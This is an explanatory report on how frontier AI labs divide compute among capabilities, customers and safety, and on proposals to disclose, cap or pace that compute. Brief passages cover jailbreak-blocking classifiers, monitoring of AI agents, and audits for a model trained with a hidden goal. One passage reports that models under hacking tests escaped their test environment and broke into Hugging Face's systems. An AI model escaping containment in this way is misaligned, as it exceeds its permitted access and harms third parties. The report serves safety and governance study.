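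A lab can also speed up once without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated what self-sustaining acceleration would require if human labour and training compute stopped growing. Each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the gain since coding agents appeared was 9% per point, though the gain had been increasing. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for a 15% gain.

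METR's findings on Anthropic, published two months after that estimate, suggest that the current figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the inputs that could reduce the figure later. If research depends heavily on large experiments, the gain from each new model should shrink as agents become plentiful and experiments stay scarce. If the gain keeps growing while a lab's research compute stays roughly constant, better judgement and smaller tests are substituting for additional compute.

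## How much compute goes to safety research and testing?

Safety work probably gets well under a tenth of a frontier lab's compute. The best figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes. If research and development used two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety got about 4% of the total, or $17 million for the week at the company's second-quarter rate of spending.

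Researchers use that money to study how to make models behave as their developers intend, test them for dangerous abilities such as hacking, audit them for hidden goals and examine how they work inside. Screening customers' queries for misuse is a separate cost that grows with sales.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of compute for safety research is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI committed 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

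The pledge was for a fixed amount of compute because it covered only what OpenAI had "secured to date". Epoch AI's growth estimates imply that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so a fifth of the chips it had running in July 2023 was at most about 20,000. By the end of 2025, that would have been little more than 1% of its fleet. The pledge was larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

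OpenAI also left the timing open. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. If the 20% share is 20,000 H100s, receiving it every year would give the team 700 million chip-hours over the four years, worth $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Receiving 5% a year would give it a quarter of that.

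Six people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. It received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people the same month. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

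Most of these people said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost influence when Altman returned. One said it had existed from the start. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%.

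In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that it would (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI's letter described the commitment as "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described safety work on current models, such as ChatGPT, as additional. Counting every safety effort makes the promise much easier to keep, since OpenAI had to test and monitor its products anyway.

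NDTV quotes Altman restating the pledge the next day as "at least 20% of the computing resources", without the words "secured to date". Read literally, that would have meant almost 350,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 instead of 20,000. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had meanwhile moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. That may have been good for the research, but it also made the team's compute harder to separate from everyone else's.

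### Proposals for a minimum share

Several researchers want labs to commit a fixed share of their resources to safety. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to move compute away from capabilities research. Their example lab starts with 64% of all its compute going to capabilities research and 4% to research that doesn't advance capabilities. That 4% is about 6% of the lab's research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure. After the change, research that doesn't advance capabilities gets 11% of all compute, and safeguard classifiers get another 11%.

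The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs devote 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 25% is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. To relate the score to danger, ptd starts with the theft of $3–6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, when the strongest public model scored 169, and assumes that danger doubles every five points. At 205, the danger would be about 150 times greater, and the possible damage would be roughly the $700 billion that ptd gives for Chernobyl.

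ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison has a problem too. A nuclear company knows what its safety money buys, such as a containment building, while a lab that gives a quarter of its chips to safety research can't know what the research will find.

The share of compute that goes to safety is also a poor measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A lab could double its safety staff without changing the share much, or raise the share by running wasteful experiments.

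Labs would also have to agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly and would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. A lab that had to meet a minimum safety share would have an incentive to count them as safety work instead.

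Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up the chips. Gan's model starts with a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Capabilities advance at this pace:

pace = *φ* × (*x* × *K*)^0.5

*K* is total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *φ* is how productive the lab's current model makes that research. *K* doubles every six months. At the original shares, the lab takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the best human experts.

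Suppose the lab raises safety from 5% to 25% by cutting capability research from 50% to 30%. Research then runs at √(30/50), or 77%, of its former speed for any given date and model. Because the square root of compute doubles every 12 months, the lab has done the same total amount of research after *T* months, where:

0.775 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

*T* = 21 months

In this model, a fivefold increase in the safety share therefore causes a three-month delay. Taking the 20 percentage points from customers instead would cause no delay but would cut their share of compute from 45% to 25%. Gan finds that whether it is cheaper to take compute from capability research or from customers depends mainly on how much of the research compute could serve customers once the research is finished. Even if all of it could, cutting research is cheaper when research takes more than about 64% of compute.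 One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Gan also finds that fixing the share in advance has little downside unless safety work advances capabilities, so how safety work is defined matters more than the exact percentage. The model's risk estimates are less useful. In the model, customer-funded safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but the 75% is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a chip-hour of safety work reduces risk.

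### The cost of safeguards and monitoring

Safeguard classifiers now need much less compute than they used to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first published system, which used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. In a test with 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the compute used for inference.

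The successor that Anthropic published in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adds only about 1%. A very cheap check looks at every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Part of the saving comes from reading the model's own internal activity, which the chips have already calculated. The average cost is:

overhead = cheap check + share sent on × expensive check

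If the first check uses almost no compute and the second uses 40% as much as the answer, sending 2.5% of exchanges to the second check gives an overhead of 1%. Anthropic could have spent at most about $3 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that level of spending, a 23.7% overhead on all traffic would come to about $700 million, and a 1% overhead would come to $30 million.

Labs also monitor their own AI agents, which can take much more compute. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI introduced it after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. With a 20% overhead,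 monitoring takes a sixth of the total compute for that work, so a lab that monitored everything this way could report a safety share of about 17% without doing any safety research.

Monitoring takes people as well as compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious go to a person. More chips would let Anthropic flag more transcripts, but people would still have to read the most serious ones.

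### Why a cheap test can miss a capability

In a test for dangerous capabilities, an agent gets a task, some tools and a limit on how many tokens it may use, and that limit affects the result. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Across the models they tested, performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, and they saw no sign of levelling off.

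If that trend holds at smaller budgets, the same agent would have completed only about four steps with a million tokens. A tester who stopped there would have seen the agent barely start the attack.

The number of attempts matters as well. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
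|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a tester who ran only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of reporting that no model could do it. If the success rate were 1%, a tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a single success.

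Attackers can try many times, and they usually know when they have succeeded. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated attempts also help with software bugs. One model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. A test budget should therefore be at least as large as what a serious attacker could spend, and probably larger, because the price of running a given model falls over time.

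More compute doesn't always raise a score. Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs in 2025, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. In most of their comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer made it less accurate. Agents can also get stuck and repeat the same mistake until the tokens run out. But testers usually have to pay for extra tokens to find out whether they help.

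The Princeton runs cost less than $2 each. If each run used 100 million tokens at an average price of $1 per million, the same number of runs would cost about $2.2 million, which helps explain why large benchmarks often have low token limits.

For a frontier lab, though, even thorough testing takes little compute. Suppose it runs 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt. That is 100 billion tokens. For a model with 150 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

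100 billion × 2 × 150 billion = 3e22 FLOP

At 5% utilisation, this takes about 170,000 H100-hours, or less than 0.1% of the 216 million chip-hours in the earlier training run example. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $340,000. A lab would repeat the tests for several versions of a model and several kinds of danger, but 20 rounds would still take under 2% of that run's chip-hours.

Designing the tests and finding people to compare the agents with can be harder than paying for tokens. For one set of 189 software tasks, METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours in total.

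### Audits and interpretability

In an alignment audit, testers look for goals or habits that a model doesn't reveal in ordinary use. Anthropic researchers tested the method in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a larger token budget can't fully make up for a lack of access.

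Anthropic later gave a similar problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. As agents take over more of the auditing, the results of an audit depend more on how much compute the auditor has.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can take a lot of compute because some methods involve training additional networks. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of networks that break down the internal activity of its Gemma 2 models into parts people can more easily understand. Training them took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, or roughly 6.5e22 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, that would cost only about $150,000, though the team also had to store about 20 million gigabytes of data.

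The same 15% of the $430 million example run would be $65 million. A lab could spend far less by studying only some of a model's layers, but a safety team doing this work could easily use more chips than it has.

### When testing was cut short

Launch dates have more clearly shortened safety testing than chip shortages have. OpenAI reportedly rushed GPT-4o through its safety tests in 2024 (The Decoder, 2024). According to the Washington Post, the team had about a week for the tests because OpenAI had already planned the launch for May. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

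In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for routine tests but less so for finding unexpected problems.

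Extra chips can shorten safety testing by letting a lab run a thousand attempts at once, but the steps within each attempt still have to run in order. An agent that writes 5 million tokens at 100 tokens a second needs about 14 hours, however many chips the lab has. People then have to read the results, find out why odd failures happened and often run the test again.

By contrast, Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while staff strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because a lab can use the chips for other work, but the delay to new models may have mattered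 more than the lost chip time.

### What outside testers can afford

A test suite of 100 billion tokens costs $100,000 at an average of $1 per million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute, which has had a budget of about £66 million a year, can afford that, but most academics can't. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough for ten attempts of 100 million tokens each at the same price.

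University researchers also have few chips of their own. In a 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most respondents had access to between one and eight GPUs at a time. They can study small open-weight models in depth, but they can't train versions of a frontier model to test a new safety method.

Labs often give established testers free access, which removes the cost but leaves the lab in control of the terms. METR doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and credits. In April 2025 it had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before release, and it warned that more work to draw out the model's abilities could have raised the scores.

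METR had much deeper access when it investigated Anthropic in 2026, but the terms let Anthropic redact much of the evidence. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. A larger compute budget wouldn't have changed what readers could check.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the split of compute. If Anthropic keeps this promise, these evaluators should have far fewer problems with access than most outside evaluators do.

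### Are chips or people scarcer?

The strongest evidence that safety research has lacked compute comes from OpenAI's superalignment team. Executives refused its requests for compute, and a source told Kahn that the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The team still published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

But the team wasn't short of chips by most researchers' standards. If it had 1% to 2% of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, it had 1,000 to 2,000, or 40 to 80 for each of its 25 members. That is probably a little more per person than at the non-profit Ai2. OpenAI's team, though, was trying to learn how to control the largest models, and experiments on those take a lot of compute even for a small team.

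In the several months before August 2024, OpenAI also lost nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). A shortage of compute may have contributed to the departures, since Leike complained about it when he resigned.

A rough calculation suggests that people are now the scarcer input at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of AI research in general:

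progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If safety research works the same way, tripling its compute with the same staff would raise progress by 64%, while tripling the staff with the same compute would raise it by 83%. The cheapest mix for a given rate of progress is 55 cents on people for every 45 cents on compute. Anthropic's $17 million of safety compute for one week comes to about $900 million a year, which would call for $1.1 billion of safety staff, or 1,100 people at $1 million each. Anthropic probably has fewer, which suggests that extra money would help its safety research more if spent on staff than on compute. This is only weak evidence, because the exponents are guesses even for ordinary research, and it wouldn't apply to a lab that gives safety a much smaller share of its compute.

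The amount of compute needed also depends on the kind of safety work. Tests for dangerous capabilities take so little of a lab's compute that skimping on tokens is hard to excuse. They are usually limited by time, access and the number of people who can design good tests. Comparing ways to train a safer model can take much more compute, because each comparison may need a sizeable training run. Interpretability research on the largest models can also need a lot.

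AI agents could make compute the main limit on all safety research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run many copies. In Tadepalli's equation, ten times the compute with a fixed human staff gives 2.8 times the progress. If agents do all the work and their number grows with the chips available, ten times the compute gives ten times the progress. A safety team's share of the chips would then also determine how many researchers it has.

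## Can a lab's use of compute be disclosed, checked and limited?

The main AI laws in force measure the compute used for a single model. They don't require a lab to disclose how it divides its chips among customers, research and safety work. In November 2026 two researchers published a detailed plan for disclosing and limiting that division, and Anthropic voluntarily slowed part of its work.

### What the law counts

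Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Developers of such models have to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is over $500 million.

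Both laws count later training by the same developer. SB 53 adds the compute used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to that of the original run, and the Commission's guidelines do the same. When a different company modifies a model, the guidelines treat that company as the developer of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3e25 FLOP, the threshold would be 1e25 FLOP.

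Neither law counts the failed experiments behind a model, so the thresholds cover a small part of a lab's compute use. A million H100s at 35% utilisation perform about 1.1e28 FLOP a year. A run at California's threshold would take less than 1% of that, and a run at the EU's less than 0.1%. Two labs that each trained one such model would look the same to a regulator even if one used its remaining chips to serve customers and the other to develop a successor.

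The thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one), and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better methods allow labs to build equally capable models below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 1e26 FLOP would take 1e25 about two years later. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were already under California's threshold.

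### How a lab would disclose its compute

Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, want labs to publish how they use all of their compute. They call the reports verified compute allocation disclosures. A lab would produce one as follows:

1. It logs the chip-hours of every job, with the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, the log includes the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training.
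2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI systems and staff classify each job as capabilities work or not. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
4. It estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in use.
5. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, its error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
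6. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The proposal illustrates the format with invented figures for an imaginary lab, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
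| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the lab's capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of the category's compute really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Sampling is a good way to find large-scale cheating if readers can recognise capabilities work from a description.

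Larsen and Dean would first add the disclosures to the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move them into documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic could already do this as a listed company. The threat of liability could also make executives check their staff's figures more carefully.

### The 15% cap

Once a lab can prove how it uses its compute, it can also prove it is keeping to a limit. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the extra time to set up a more lasting system. They say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan.

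A year is plausible given how fast the labs are growing. Suppose a lab quadruples its compute every year and cuts its capabilities share from 66% to 15%. Its research compute returns to the old level once the whole fleet has grown by a factor of:

66 / 15 = 4.4

At fourfold annual growth, this takes ln 4.4 / ln 4 = 1.07 years, or about 13 months. If the lab had started at 50%, it would take 10 months. Applying Gan's equation for the pace of research to the same cut gives a delay of about nine months.

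These calculations assume that every leading lab obeys the cap, that the work doesn't move elsewhere and that research depends heavily on compute. They also show a weakness of percentage caps, which let research compute keep growing with the fleet. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a much tighter split, with at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It conceded that a constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less than it would be later.

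The assumption that AI progress depends on compute is the hardest to check. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But the paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software-only intelligence explosion from the start. If researchers or AI agents can easily make up for missing chips, a cap on compute would delay progress much less than the model predicts.

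METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that compute also matters a great deal. As AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Once Tadepalli accounts for that extra compute, AI's own share falls below half. This supports a cap on compute, though Tadepalli partly infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentive to provide it.

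### Ways round the cap

Larsen and Dean say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give labs a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, which they have only proposed, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21%, and the 13-month delay would shrink to 10 months. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 16%, which would hardly matter.

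Outside compute is one of the loopholes that most worry the AI Futures Project. A lab under a cap could pay another company to generate training data or run reinforcement learning attempts, then use the results. It could also train on the answers it gives its customers, so that compute used to serve them would also contribute to research. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, and would rely on auditors, interviews with staff and harsh penalties to enforce the bans. A lab could also generate a large stock of data before the cap started.

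An auditor therefore has to check that the lab uses its visible compute as reported and that it has no hidden compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other way of slowing a lab down requires the same two checks. A ban on large training runs, for example, doesn't work if the lab can train on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Finding the chips a lab itself uses should be manageable, because most are in the data centres of a few suppliers that bill the lab. Work that another company does for the lab on its own chips is much harder to find.

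Misclassified work is the other major loophole, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. Researchers short of chips would have a reason to describe their projects as safety work, much as researchers at Ai2 marked every job as high priority.

Westover and Sheffield say the simplest solution would be to count everything a lab does as capabilities work. But then a lab couldn't move its chips to safety research or to serving customers, and they see serving customers as a benefit because it spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. They therefore propose a narrower definition, whose exemptions for safety research and product development could be dropped if they prove too hard to police. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which keeps the audit manageable but would miss an important method that a researcher found through small experiments.

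The AI Futures Project's August plan avoids much of this problem by requiring labs to publish the code and results of their safety research. A lab that used chips reserved for safety to do capabilities research would be paying for work it had to share with its competitors. But a lab might keep its best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The plan would therefore start with a safety minimum of only about 5% and allow some exceptions to publication.

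### Secrecy, rivals and efficiency

An auditor with access to a lab's logs could see its most valuable secrets, including code, datasets and the direction of its research. Even the public summary might show competitors that a lab was preparing a large training run. Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's evidence suggests that labs will resist broad disclosure even when they cooperate with evaluators. Some customers also have agreements under which the lab doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. The proposed logs would leave these transcripts out, so the auditor would have to judge without them whether the work really was for customers.

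Labs would also be reluctant to accept a cap that their competitors ignored. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each US lab risks losing ground if it slows down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Verified disclosures would help by letting each lab see whether the others were keeping their promises.

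US limits on compute wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can afford to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But if both countries started by using 66% of their compute for capabilities research and only the US cut its share to 15%, its advantage in research compute would fall to about two to one. Several US companies would share that compute, and Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely. It concludes that the US can gain at most a year or so by acting alone, so a one-year delay would use up most of that margin.

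A cap on chip-hours also doesn't stop labs from using each chip-hour more efficiently. If engineers doubled utilisation in experiments, a 15% cap would allow as much research as a 30% cap did before, and the 13-month delay would fall to about seven months. A cap would give labs more reason to look for such gains, but they would have found some of them anyway, so the delay would shrink by less in practice.

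In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes the broader criticism that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means or how to enforce it. Leicht still expects governments to try it at some point, and worries that they will pick a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Larsen and Dean's proposal at least specifies what a lab would record, publish and limit, which makes its flaws easier to find.

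### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

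Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits of this kind, along with risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The proposed legal waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days.

The table compares forecasts of how much these measures would delay milestones. All the figures for Anthropic's measures and the longer wait come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent of one another. They also rest on the assumption that labs keep to the waiting periods the whole time AI is taking over AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the first set, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and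 Bostock, 2026) gives the second.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
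| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay has so little effect because it stopped one training run while research continued. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 14% more out of the same chips. A 90-day run could then reach its original target in 79 days, recovering 11 of the 42 days lost. Later models need hardly be late, because researchers kept working on them during the delay. Lifland calls the improvements that build up during such a delay a "software overhang". They could produce a sudden jump when training resumes, and other developers could steal them in the meantime.

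The forecast of 2 to 3 days is a median from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views are reasonable, since six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor without much changing when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities. Anthropic may also have given up more than six weeks, since a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

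The 14-day wait has a larger effect in these forecasts because it applies to every new frontier model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still considers it hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would be needed once AI was rapidly improving itself, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay is less than half that, because during each wait researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

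elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more as AI does more of the research. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block training or deployment when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on a similar approach, in which a lab must convince auditors that each model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for a model capable of serious harm, so Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models under commercial pressure. A compute share is a much cruder measure of danger than a safety case, but auditors could agree on what they were measuring.

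On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, that would impose both a cap and a waiting period from April 2027. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The waiting period would run from the last change to a model's parameters, so each update would restart it. Developers could still test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety work during the wait. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.
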